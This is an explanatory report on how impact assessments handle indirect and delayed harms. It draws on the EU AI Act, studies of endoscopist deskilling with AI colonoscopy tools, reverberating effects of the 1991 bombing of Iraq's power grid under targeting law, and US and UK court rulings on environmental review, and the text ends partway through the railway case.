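# Accounting for second-order and delayed harms in AI impact assessments

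## What an AI impact assessment covers and where indirect harm enters

An impact assessment is a structured study of the likely effects of a project, policy or system, used to inform a decision about it. The modern form dates from 1970, when US federal agencies first had to describe the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Governments and companies later adapted the method to city budgets, privacy, human rights and, from the late 2010s, AI.

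An assessor of an AI system usually starts by checking how often its answers are wrong and whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. But many harms are indirect. A tool can give good advice for years while the people who rely on it lose the ability to manage without it. Employers who buy it may hire fewer beginners, which nobody could see by inspecting the tool's answers. People working in targeting law, environmental review, fuel regulation and health forecasting had to deal with effects of this kind before AI assessors did. They faced much the same difficulty in deciding how far to follow a chain of causes and what to do with an estimate that becomes less certain at each step.

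### The usual steps

Most assessments begin by setting the scope, the range of effects the assessor has to consider. The assessor then predicts those effects, judges how much they matter (based on their size, their likelihood, who bears them and whether anyone can undo them), and plans remedies, which may include dropping the project. The last step is monitoring, which means measuring what happens after release and acting on the results.

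An assessment can miss indirect harm at any of these points, but scope probably matters most, because nobody predicts an effect that lies outside it. Legal rules on scope often depend on reasonable foreseeability, which means whether a competent person with the available information should have expected the effect. Prediction gets harder as the chain of causes gets longer. If a harm needs three steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a chance of about one in three, and an assessor who is unsure of each figure will be very unsure of the product. Monitoring can catch harms that nobody predicted, but only if someone recorded conditions before release.

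The main AI impact assessment frameworks differ in who has to use them. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete before they automate administrative decisions. The score places a system in one of four levels, based partly on how long its effects last and whether they are reversible. Higher levels carry stricter requirements. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, offers any organisation voluntary guidance on assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups and societies.

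The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU AI Act is a legal duty on deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. (Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.) It binds public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the European Commission's online text, the deployer must describe six things before first use:

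- the process in which the system will serve;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the groups that its use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the measures to take if the risks materialise, including a way to complain.

The results go to the market surveillance authority, and the deployer has to update the assessment when any element changes.

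None of this applies until 2 December 2027. The European Union postponed the original start date of 2 August 2026, citing the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. It made the change in the AI Omnibus, an amending law published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The same law lets deployers complete parts of the assessment by cross-referencing a data protection impact assessment, which studies the risks in handling personal data. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut that narrows the exercise to data protection. The six elements neither mention nor exclude harm that arises through changes in behaviour or prices, so it is largely up to the deployer how far to look.

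### Kinds of harm, and what current evaluations catch

Direct harm comes from a system's output or action without an intermediate step, as when a diagnostic program gives a wrong diagnosis and the patient goes untreated. Second-order harm, also called indirect harm, reaches people through at least one intermediate step, such as a change in behaviour, prices or institutions. For example, if doctors who work with the program become less attentive, a patient it never examined may be harmed.

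Delayed harm appears well after the act that caused it, whether the route is direct or indirect. A radiation overdose from a faulty treatment plan is direct harm even if the cancer takes twenty years to appear. A pricing algorithm that sets off a round of price rises among competitors can cause second-order harm within a day. Cumulative harm comes from many acts or systems together, even if each does little alone. For example, applicants with a gap in their work history lose one job opportunity if a single employer's software rejects them, but they may find no job at all if most employers buy the same software.

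In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that current AI evaluations capture first-order effects, meaning a system's immediate outputs, but miss second-order ones. The dominant method is the benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, usually built from single questions and single answers. A benchmark can measure how often a model answers correctly, but not what a person then does with the answer or whether that person works differently a year later. According to the paper, testing in realistic settings captures some second-order effects. Programme evaluation, which social scientists use to study whether an intervention worked, captures second-order effects as well as broader social changes, which the paper calls third-order. The paper recommends that AI evaluators borrow from these fields by running trials with ordinary users and agreeing early with the people concerned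 on what would count as a change.

*Reality Check* defines "second-order" by time as well as by causal steps, so the late radiation cancer would count. But an assessor mostly has to wait for a slow direct harm to appear, while an indirect harm requires evidence about every step in between. *Reality Check* is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and it leaves open how much harm the usual tests miss. Programme evaluation is decades old, which suggests that methods are less scarce than people to apply them to AI and time to wait for the results.

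### A worked example: colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools that mark suspicious spots on the screen raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examines how doctors used to such a tool perform when it is off.

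Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopies in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations after the introduction at each clinic, while the doctors were getting used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

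| Period | Examinations | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After adoption, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After adoption, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.6 to 10.5. If the earlier rate had held, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients. They found them in 145, about 39 fewer.

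The figure of 184 is a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the system, and here the choice of baseline determines whether the tool appears to help or harm. Detection was about three percentage points higher with the AI on than in examinations with it off in the same months. Compared with the same clinics before they bought the AI, detection with it on was about three points lower, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues infer that the randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group who also use AI on other days may already have become worse at working unaided.

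Attribution, which means showing how much of an observed harm is due to a particular cause, is harder. All four clinics adopted the tool, so there was no clinic without AI to compare them with. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take patients off their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. A different mix of patients, or busier doctors, could lower the rate with no loss of skill. The association remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex (an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 would mean no difference), but the researchers could adjust only for what the clinics recorded, and they had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The two clinics with the highest starting rates had the biggest falls, which would also happen by chance if those starting rates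 had been unusually high for them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also advised against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Two other studies found no such loss. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single Japanese centre that used AI in half of its endoscopy units from 2021 to 2023. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. But doctors may improve over three years for unrelated reasons, which could hide a loss, so attribution is a problem for reassuring results too.

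Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors in three phases: before AI, with it, and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, which does not require laboratory analysis. Between the first and last phases, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2% among the six experienced doctors and rose from 31.9% to 36.3% among the seven less experienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant.

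This was not a direct replication, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still switching between days with it and days without. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the tool. Their result also does not rule out a loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in cancer detection, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, and that seems right. An assessor today could reasonably treat deskilling as plausible, possibly temporary and of unknown size.

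### An impact on paper and a harm in life

A fall in detection, however well measured, would harm patients through the cancers that an examination should have prevented, and the Polish figures provide little evidence about those. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), so the missed growths may have been mostly minor ones. Evidence of benefit is limited in the same way. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces cancer cases or deaths.

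*Assembling Accountability*, Data & Society's study of impact assessment in five older fields, draws a general distinction between impacts and harms. It uses "impact" for a measure that institutions construct so that they can act together, and "harm" for what happens to people. With a hiring algorithm, the impact might be different error rates for men and women, and the harm is unfair exclusion from a job. An impact can be a poor measure of the harm. When Menlo Park in California considered a new development in 2016, its consultants expressed the effects on schooling, street safety and jobs as costs or gains to the city budget. That made the effects comparable, but a worse education counted only as far as it cost the city money.

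Data & Society advises keeping the measured impact as close as possible to the harm. The advice is sound, but following it is slow when the harm is delayed. Cancer diagnoses would be a far better measure than detection rates, but they would take years to collect, and a clinic has to decide now whether to buy the tool.

What an assessment records also depends on who can be held responsible. Data & Society borrow from the political scientist Mark Bovens the idea that accountability needs an actor that must explain itself and a forum that can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. A company's voluntary audit of its own product does not meet this standard. Data & Society also argue that a harm becomes a recognised impact only where someone can be answerable for it, which makes second-order harms harder to recognise. If doctors lose skill, the fault might lie with the manufacturer,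 the clinic or the doctors, and each can blame the others. Article 27 would not settle who is answerable, because it covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. A polyp detector counts as high-risk because it is a medical device under product law, so the clinic would not owe a fundamental rights assessment.

Three questions therefore apply to every case of indirect or delayed harm, in AI or elsewhere. Where did the assessor stop following the causal chain? How did the assessor estimate the harm, and how well did the estimate match later evidence? Who had to make the assessment, and what were the consequences if it was poor or missing?

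## Iraq's electricity grid in 1991 and indirect harm in the law of targeting

The law of targeting governs what an armed force may attack. It requires a kind of impact assessment before every attack, in which the commander compares the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage. For many years lawyers counted only the harm around the point of impact. They now also discuss reverberating effects, which are civilian harms that an attack causes, but not immediately. A standard example is the 1991 bombing of Iraq's power stations.

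### From power stations to disease

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United Nations imposed economic sanctions. In early 1991, a US-led alliance expelled the Iraqi army in a six-week war. Alliance aircraft attacked Iraq's electricity system, and generating capacity fell to 15% of its pre-war level. That figure comes from a 2016 article by Isabel Robinson and Ellen Nohle of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, cites the article in the Lieber Institute's *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* (2025).

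The International Study Team's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991) describes what followed step by step, based on visits by 87 researchers to Iraq's thirty largest cities that August and September. Engineers had by then used salvaged parts to restore generation to about 68% of the 1990 peak load, but pumps and treatment plants still lacked reliable power. Where water pressure fell, taps ran dry, and people drew water from rivers or from holes they dug in the mains. Sewage treatment had stopped in Baghdad and the south for lack of electricity, so raw sewage ran into the rivers. Of 158 household water samples, 106 tested positive for gross contamination with coliform bacteria, a sign of faeces. Sewage had backed up into the wards at several hospitals. Typhoid, cholera and gastroenteritis were epidemic.

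Human Rights Watch quoted a description of Iraq in 1991 as a country sent back to a "pre-industrial age" while still dependent on energy and technology. That dependence is a fair explanation of why the damage spread so far. A power cut stops the water supply in a city with electric pumps but does little harm to a village that uses wells and latrines.

Electricity was not the only cause, though, and perhaps not the main one. The Study Team's engineers thought that shortages of spare parts and chlorine impaired water treatment more than war damage did, and that power shortages also limited it substantially. Food prices had risen by 1,500 to 2,000 per cent, and rations covered at best half of what people needed. After the ceasefire, rebellions broke out in the Kurdish north and the Shiite south. GulfLINK's *Health Conditions in Iraq and Prospects for the Future* (1995), an assessment by the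 US military's medical intelligence centre that probably dates from mid-1991 and was later released by the Pentagon, reports that this fighting damaged hospitals more than the air war had. It names the breakdown of public services, including water purification and electricity, as the primary cause of worsening health.

By November the same centre had changed its emphasis. The Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center's *Iraq* (1991) attributed the excess disease more to the regime's unequal repair of public health services than to the war or the sanctions. This is compatible with the earlier judgement, since a government can fail to repair a pump that bombs have broken. But the later judgement puts the responsibility on Iraq's government, and it came from an agency of the United States, which had taken part in the bombing.

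### How many people died

Researchers could not count these deaths individually, because a gastroenteritis death caused by the war looks the same as one that would have happened anyway. They had to estimate excess deaths, the number above a baseline of deaths expected without the war.

The Study Team estimated child deaths with a household survey. Interviewers independent of the Iraqi authorities asked women aged 15 to 49 for the dates of birth and death of every child born since the start of 1985. Of 16,076 children, 768 had died. According to *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (1992), under-five mortality was 3.2 times as high after the war began as before it (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 3.7), and more than 46,900 additional children died between January and August 1991. Mortality rose 1.7-fold in Baghdad and 5.3-fold in the north. Power failed across the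 country, so this regional gap suggests that the uprisings and refugee flight account for a good part of the total, although services also returned sooner in Baghdad.

With funding from Greenpeace, the demographer Beth Osborne Daponte estimated deaths at all ages. Daponte (1993), in *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath*, projected the 1987 census forward to 1991, which gave a population of 18.4 million. At normal death rates, including 37 infant deaths per 1,000 births, about 110,000 people would have died that year. She then used the Study Team's post-war rate of 93 infant deaths per 1,000 births to infer death rates at other ages from model life tables, which are standard schedules demographers use when they know the rates at only one or two ages. Subtracting the expected deaths left about 111,000 deaths from the war's effects on health. She estimated that the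 bombing itself killed 3,500 civilians, about one for every 32 deaths from health effects.

Daponte acknowledged weaknesses in her estimate. Model life tables describe ordinary populations, and nobody knew whether death rates after a war follow the same pattern by age. She also applied the rate from the August survey to the whole year, assuming that an underestimate for the first half would cancel an overestimate for the second. She rejected the Study Team's pre-war infant mortality rate of 32.5 as too low, partly because the team had dropped records with missing information. She still used its post-war rate as the best available, so her total depends heavily on a single survey that she had reason to doubt.

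She also reports a rival US Census Bureau estimate of 70,000 deaths, which used a much higher baseline infant mortality rate of 67. That baseline was probably out of date, since surveys from 1989 and 1990 had put the rate in the low 40s.

| Estimate | Whose deaths | Rate without the war, per 1,000 births | Rate after it | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study Team survey | Under-fives, January to August 1991 | 43 (under-five) | 128 (under-five) | 46,900 |
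| Daponte | All ages, 1991 | 37 (infant) | 93 (infant) | 111,000 |
| US Census Bureau | All ages | 67 (infant) | 81 (infant) | 70,000 |

Infant mortality rises by 56 points in Daponte's calculation and by only 14 in the Bureau's, yet the Bureau's total is almost two-thirds of hers. The infant rates cannot explain the whole difference, and much of it must come from the assumptions about population and older people.

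Several different claims use the figure of 70,000 deaths. Robinson and Nohle, as Kolb reports them, give about 70,000 civilian deaths from the attacks on the electrical system. The Census Bureau's 70,000 covers all the war's indirect effects on health. Daponte's 70,000 are the children under 15 among the 111,000. The Christian Science Monitor's *War Still Pounds Iraqis* attributes more than 70,000 deaths of under-fives in 1991 to the war and the sanctions together, which looks like the Study Team's eight-month figure extended to a full year (46,900 × 12/8 = 70,350). None of these calculations isolated the effect of the attacks on power stations, so there is little support for attributing 70,000 deaths to the damage to the grid alone. In *Wartime estimates of Iraqi civilian casualties*, Daponte (2007) concluded that separating the effects of war from those of sanctions "can be impossible".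 She suggested that statisticians might do best to publish death rates for each period and let political scientists debate the causes.

Later evidence makes the numbers look less reliable. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared a 1999 UNICEF survey, for which Saddam Hussein's government supplied the interviewers in most of the country, with three national surveys done after his fall. According to the 1999 data, under-five mortality in the centre and south jumped from 59 to 116 per 1,000 between 1990 and 1991 and stayed high. The surveys of 2004, 2006 and 2011 show only a slight rise. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the government rigged the 1999 results to get the sanctions lifted. They also discuss a 1995 survey in Baghdad that led to an estimate of 567,000 child deaths. When researchers went back to the mothers, they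 could not confirm many of the deaths recorded in the survey.

The rigging does not affect the estimates for 1991, which were made years earlier from other data. But Dyson and Cetorelli also judge that the Study Team probably understated child mortality before the war and overstated it for 1991, and both errors inflate the increase. Daponte had replaced the low baseline, so only the high post-war rate affects her total. The Census Bureau assumed a smaller rise, which might still be too large. The estimate of 3,500 direct deaths is unaffected, because Daponte built it from reports of individual incidents.

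The Study Team's estimate of 46,900 deaths corresponds to a rise of 85 points in the under-five mortality rate. If the true rise was ten points, the same scaling gives roughly 5,500 deaths. The later surveys are also biased, because older women tend to leave out children who died long ago. The organisers of the 2004 survey found so few deaths at first that they interviewed every household again. A cautious estimate might be between several thousand and several tens of thousands of child deaths, from all causes connected with the crisis. Even the low end exceeds the number of civilians the bombs killed directly.

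Forecasts were no more reliable. A Harvard medical team that visited in the spring predicted 170,000 additional child deaths in 1991. The American GulfLINK assessment objected that the team had two weeks of data and had assumed no improvement over the summer. The objection was probably right, but the assessment also conceded that nobody had a reliable baseline for disease in Iraq.

### Why the rule covers indirect harm

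The rule of proportionality is in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" incidental death or injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, if the harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts Article 51 as customary law, which binds every state. The rule applies only to attacks on lawful targets. A power station can be a lawful target if it supplies the army, and whether it also supplies a hospital is then considered under the proportionality rule.

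Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a study for the think tank Chatham House, gives the fullest argument that the proportionality rule extends to reverberating effects. Much of the argument depends on the word "direct", which the drafters applied to the military advantage but not to the harm. Injury also includes disease, so if bombing a power station shuts down a water plant and people fall ill as a result, the illness counts, provided that it meets two tests.

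Under the test of causation, a harm counts if it would not have occurred without the attack. Gillard makes one exception, for harm that results from another actor's conduct and does not arise from the attack's physical effects. If the enemy executes prisoners in revenge for an air raid, those deaths do not count. If sanctions prevent a city from buying parts for a damaged water plant, the resulting disease does count, because it began with physical damage that the sanctions only made worse. The same reasoning counters the American assessment of November 1991. A government that repairs some districts and neglects others aggravates the harm, but the pumps are still out of order because the grid was bombed.

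The other test is reasonable foreseeability, a phrase also used to set limits in environmental law. Targeting law judges foreseeability by the standard of a reasonable person in the attacker's position, regardless of what the actual commander had in mind. A harm can be reasonably foreseeable even if it occurs many steps or a long time after the attack. The extra steps and time may make the harm less likely, and a less likely harm gets less weight when the commander compares it with the military advantage. Gillard therefore separates the question of whether a harm belongs in the assessment from the question of how much weight it should get.

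Proportionality is assessed for each attack, which makes cumulative harm hard to take into account. Gillard's *Some Reflections on the "Incidental Harm" Side of Proportionality Assessments* notes general agreement that an "attack" is more than a single strike and less than a whole campaign. A grid can often survive the loss of one station because others take up the load, and Kolb remarks that the shelling of Gaza's only power plant in 2014 would look different if there had been alternatives. An air force that destroys a national grid over several weeks could therefore find each attack proportionate even though the cumulative harm is enormous. The rule does not obviously prevent this unless each assessment takes account of the damage already done.

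### What a reasonable commander should know

Courts and lawyers express the standard through an imagined person. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia referred to a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", while military lawyers usually refer to a reasonable commander. Robinson and Nohle use past practice, data and the context of the attack to decide what such a commander should foresee. Clark Orr's 2021 summary for the Center for Civilians in Conflict gives a similar list, but adds intelligence reports and includes the length of the conflict and any sanctions in force under context.

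The harm an attack causes depends partly on the condition the system was already in. Suppose a water plant is running at half capacity after years of war. A power cut that a healthy plant could withstand may leave this one unable to supply the city, and a commander who knows its condition, or could easily find out, has to expect that result. Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *Strengthening the protection of civilian infrastructure in armed conflict*, makes the general point that an assessment may have to account for the infrastructure's baseline condition and the links between services.

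Article 57 of the Protocol also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that it would not break the rule. What is feasible varies, since a staff that has spent weeks on a list of targets can consult civil engineers, as the ICRC recommends, but an officer under fire cannot. A commander who knows more than the minimum must use the extra knowledge.

Kolb, in the piece for the Lieber Institute, doubts that the harm in Iraq was foreseeable by this standard. He thinks that armed forces in 1991 were not sufficiently aware of such long-term effects and learned of them from the war itself. One document that counts against him is a note on "Effects of Bombing on Disease Occurrence in Baghdad", which American analysts addressed to the army's command in the Gulf on 22 January 1991, less than a week into the war. The note, released as the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence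 Center's *Disease Information* (1991), singled out food- and waterborne diseases. It shows that specialists in the same armed forces could work out the link between bombing and disease within days, from information they already had. On an objective test, this weakens the claim that the harm was unforeseeable, at least for attacks planned after that date. The note does not establish that the people who chose the first targets had seen such an analysis, or that anyone expected deaths on a particular scale.

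### The case for stopping earlier

Others take a narrower view. Under the 2016 edition of the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, an attacker does not need to consider remote harms, such as job losses after the bombing of a tank factory. Some indirect harms do count, such as the deaths of hospital patients very soon after the destruction of the power station that supplies the hospital. The experts who drafted a manual on air and missile warfare could not agree on how far the calculation should include reverberating effects. The military law writers Ian Henderson and Kate Reece doubt that a commander can properly weigh effects that are too uncertain.

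The objection is serious because other people can act between the attack and the harm. Engineers may repair the station in a week or never, aid agencies may bring generators, and residents may boil their water or leave. The commander controls none of this. A proportionality judgement still needs some estimate of the harm, and plausible figures for child deaths in Iraq differ about tenfold more than thirty years later. Experts with surveys have not been able to settle the size of the harm, so it seems a lot to expect an officer to estimate it before the attack. In the law of state responsibility, the International Law Commission excludes from compensation any damage "too indirect, remote or uncertain to be appraised".

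Gillard replies that those who want to exclude remote harm never explain what "remote" means or how the criterion would set a limit. She adds that other people's actions make harm harder to foresee, but are no reason to exclude harm that remains foreseeable. She seems to have the stronger argument on scope. The text contains no test of remoteness, and even the American manual follows the chain from the power station to the hospital, so the dispute is about how far along that chain harm still counts, not whether indirect harm can count.

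Her answer does move the difficulty to deciding how much weight each harm gets. Nobody has a formula for this, and a harm that is included but given almost no weight might as well have been left out. Kolb adds that a commander in doubt does not have to assume the worst case and may go ahead if it is unclear whether excessive harm will follow. Still, including indirect harms has a practical effect, because an officer who has to consider the water supply must find out what the power station feeds.

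Two hypothetical cases show how close the two sides are on the facts. Kolb describes an exercise in which an attack slightly damages a power station and the commander reasonably expects quick repairs, but an exceptional shortage of parts prevents them. Kolb thinks the resulting harm was not foreseeable. Gillard counts the harm from a damaged water plant in a country that cannot import parts because of sanctions. The cases differ in what the commander could know. Iraq in January 1991 resembles Gillard's case, since the sanctions had been in force for five months and foreign companies had built or supplied all its power stations.

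### The position since 2022

In 2022 a group of states adopted a political declaration on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas. According to Morais Figueiredo, they committed to ensuring that their armed forces consider reasonably foreseeable indirect effects on civilians as well as direct ones. The preamble lists displacement, psychological harm, and loss of access to health care, water and electricity, a list that goes beyond what some states accept under Article 51. The declaration is a policy commitment and does not amend the treaty.

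Writing in 2026, Morais Figueiredo sees a growing consensus that proportionality includes reasonably foreseeable reverberating effects, even where nobody can state their exact scale. She also argues that foreseeability changes with experience, so each documented case makes it harder for later commanders to claim they could not have foreseen the harm. Kolb, writing in 2025, considers the water supply of a desert city such as Aleppo an easy case because even "an untalented commander" would see the danger. Other cases are harder, such as debris from a destroyed satellite that may hit another satellite years later.

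It is much less clear what armed forces do in practice. Morais Figueiredo finds that state practice is neither transparent nor consistent, and that there is limited understanding of how most militaries include these effects in their planning. When Gillard looked for real attacks that states regarded as lawful or unlawful under the rule, she found that the information was often classified. The attacker makes the assessment, judges it and usually keeps it secret. An officer who realises that the harm would be excessive must cancel or suspend the attack, which is a stronger consequence than most impact assessments carry, but outsiders can seldom tell whether anyone assessed the harm. In Mark Bovens's terms, the attacker is an actor with a duty, but usually no forum can examine how the actor performed it.

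### What carries over to AI

None of these lawyers writes about AI developers, so the comparison is an analogy with no legal force. The most useful part is probably the separation of scope, meaning which harms to include, from weight, meaning how much each one counts. An assessor who omits lost skills as too speculative is applying a test of remoteness without saying where the limit lies. Under Gillard's approach, the assessor would include every harm that a competent person should foresee and give less weight to the doubtful ones, and other people could then dispute those weights.

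The duty to look for indirect harm would be heavier for a developer than for most commanders. What counts as a reasonable effort depends on time and resources, and a company that spends months preparing a system can consult specialists and run trials with ordinary users. The number of people exposed also matters. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 seems remote to any individual, but among ten million users it would affect about 1,000 people. Unlike a commander who has already dropped bombs, the developer can also change or withdraw the system later, although that alone will not restore skills people have lost in the meantime.

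Developers have less past experience to draw on than military commanders. Commanders can learn from decades of damaged grids, and any engineer can tell them that an electric pump stops without current. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how doctors, pupils or employers change after years with an AI system. Since the Polish colonoscopy study, the maker of a similar tool could hardly call a loss of skill unforeseeable, even though the Norwegian and Japanese results leave its size in doubt. For a new kind of product there may be no such study, which would leave the developer in roughly the position Kolb describes for the air forces of 1991. A standard based on experience therefore gives the least protection to the first people exposed, unless someone has a duty to gather that experience as it happens.

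To work for AI, the rule would need a different limit on indirect harm. Gillard excludes harm that comes from another actor's conduct rather than from the physical effects of the attack, which is a workable limit for bombs. But software seldom breaks anything, and almost all its indirect harms depend on what other people decide to do, so this exclusion, taken literally, would remove most second-order harm from an AI assessment. It might be better to count harm from responses that would ordinarily be expected, such as an employer hiring fewer juniors after buying software that does junior work. The lost jobs would still fall outside Article 51, which covers only death, injury and damage to objects, so an AI rule would also need its own list of harms.

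## How far courts follow a causal chain in the Uinta Basin Railway and Horse Hill cases

Authorities that approve railways and oil wells also have to deal with harm that depends on other people's decisions. A new railway may do modest damage itself but lead other companies to drill, refine and burn far more oil. Two supreme courts recently reached opposite results on this kind of harm. In June 2024 the UK Supreme Court held that a county council should have assessed the emissions from burning the oil produced at Horse Hill, a small well site in Surrey. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency could approve a railway in Utah's Uinta Basin without fully assessing the drilling and refining it would encourage.

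Both cases are about environmental impact assessment, in which a public authority must publish its findings and take comments before it decides. In both countries the authority may approve a harmful project if it has considered the harm, but a court can annul an approval that rests on an incomplete assessment. The authority can approve the project again after a fuller study, though by then the developer may have lost years.

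### Indirect effects in American law

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to prepare a "detailed" statement on the environmental impact of major projects that they build, fund or approve. The original text did not mention indirect effects. Agencies took that term from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued in 1978. Under those regulations, direct effects occur at the same time and place as the project. Indirect effects also result from the project, but they are "later in time or farther removed in distance, but are still reasonably foreseeable". The main examples were growth that a project induces, changes in land use or population density, and the resulting effects on air, water and ecosystems. If a new road would predictably bring a housing estate, the assessment of the road had to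 cover the estate too.

The Council dropped the distinction between direct and indirect effects in 2020, restored it in 2022, and rescinded all its NEPA regulations in 2025. Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, writes in *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that the regulations had played a key role in coordinating agencies and guiding courts. The Act still requires agencies to assess effects, and since a 2023 amendment it has referred to reasonably foreseeable ones. But no government-wide regulation now identifies induced growth as one of them.

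### An 88-mile railway and the oil it would carry

The Uinta Basin holds large reserves of waxy crude, an oil so thick that producers truck it over the mountains in heated tankers. In 2020 a group of seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses railways, for permission to build 88 miles of track to the national network. The group expected the line mainly to carry crude to Gulf Coast refineries, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Howe reports in *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review* that the railway would quadruple production at Utah's largest oil and gas fields.

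The Board's environmental statement, about 3,600 pages with its appendices, covered the line's effects on wetlands, wildlife, air quality and recreation in detail. It also followed part of the causal chain from the line to the oil, forecasting how many wells companies might add and estimating that the extra oil would cause between 0.04 and 0.1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, depending on the market. The upper figure is about what Sweden or Ireland emits.

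The Board declined to analyse these effects further. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) summarises its two legal reasons. Railways must carry any lawful goods customers bring them, so the Board generally cannot restrict the cargo, and it has no say in where the oil goes or how anyone uses it. The Board also called future wells speculative. It approved the line in December 2021, concluding that the transport and economic benefits outweighed the environmental harm. One member, Oberman, dissented, arguing that the Board could refuse permission because of the oil, since stimulating production was the railway's "entire purpose".

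Environmental groups sued, as did Eagle County, Colorado, which nearly all the oil trains would pass through. In 2023 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit annulled the approval. It held that the extra drilling and refining were reasonably foreseeable, and that the Board should have used expected train traffic to estimate the pollution in the regions that would receive the oil. The Board licenses railways according to "public convenience and necessity", and the court read that phrase as broad enough to let the Board refuse a line because of the harm from oil. The court also found errors unrelated to drilling or refining, such as gaps in the analysis of the existing track beside the Colorado River. The Supreme Court did not review those findings.

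### Why the majority stopped at the railway

All eight justices who took part voted to reverse the appeals court's ruling on drilling and refining. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five of them. His main argument about causation was that the wells and refineries are separate from the railway, while NEPA concerns the "proposed action". An effect of the railway itself can count even if it appears far away or much later, as when run-off from a project harms fish many miles downstream. But the agency does not have to study the effects of a separate project, even a foreseeable one that nobody would build without the railway. The majority said the separate project breaks the chain of proximate causation, the legal term for a causal link close enough to make someone responsible.

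Kavanaugh's example was a housing development that someone might one day build near a highway. This is almost exactly the induced growth that the 1978 regulations gave as a typical indirect effect. The majority kept the term "indirect effects" but applied it mostly to pollution that travels, and excluded most effects of other people's responses to the project.

Another reason was that other agencies, not the Board, regulate wells and refineries. The majority relied on *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen*, a 2004 ruling that an agency is not the legally relevant cause of an effect it has no power to prevent.

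Much of the opinion, however, is about who decides the scope of an assessment. Kavanaugh wrote that courts should defer to an agency's choices if they "fall within a broad zone of reasonableness". A court need not overturn an approval because of a flawed statement unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently with better information. On this reasoning, the Board could have won even if a longer analysis would have been better practice.

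The majority justified this deference partly as a way to reduce delay. Kavanaugh argued that strict courts had made agencies write ever longer statements for fear of being sued, and that opponents had used NEPA against wind and solar farms as well as railways. Congress had acted on similar concerns in 2023, when it limited most statements to 150 pages and two years. Farber objects that Kavanaugh cited no evidence for his account and that research on whether NEPA causes delay is mixed.

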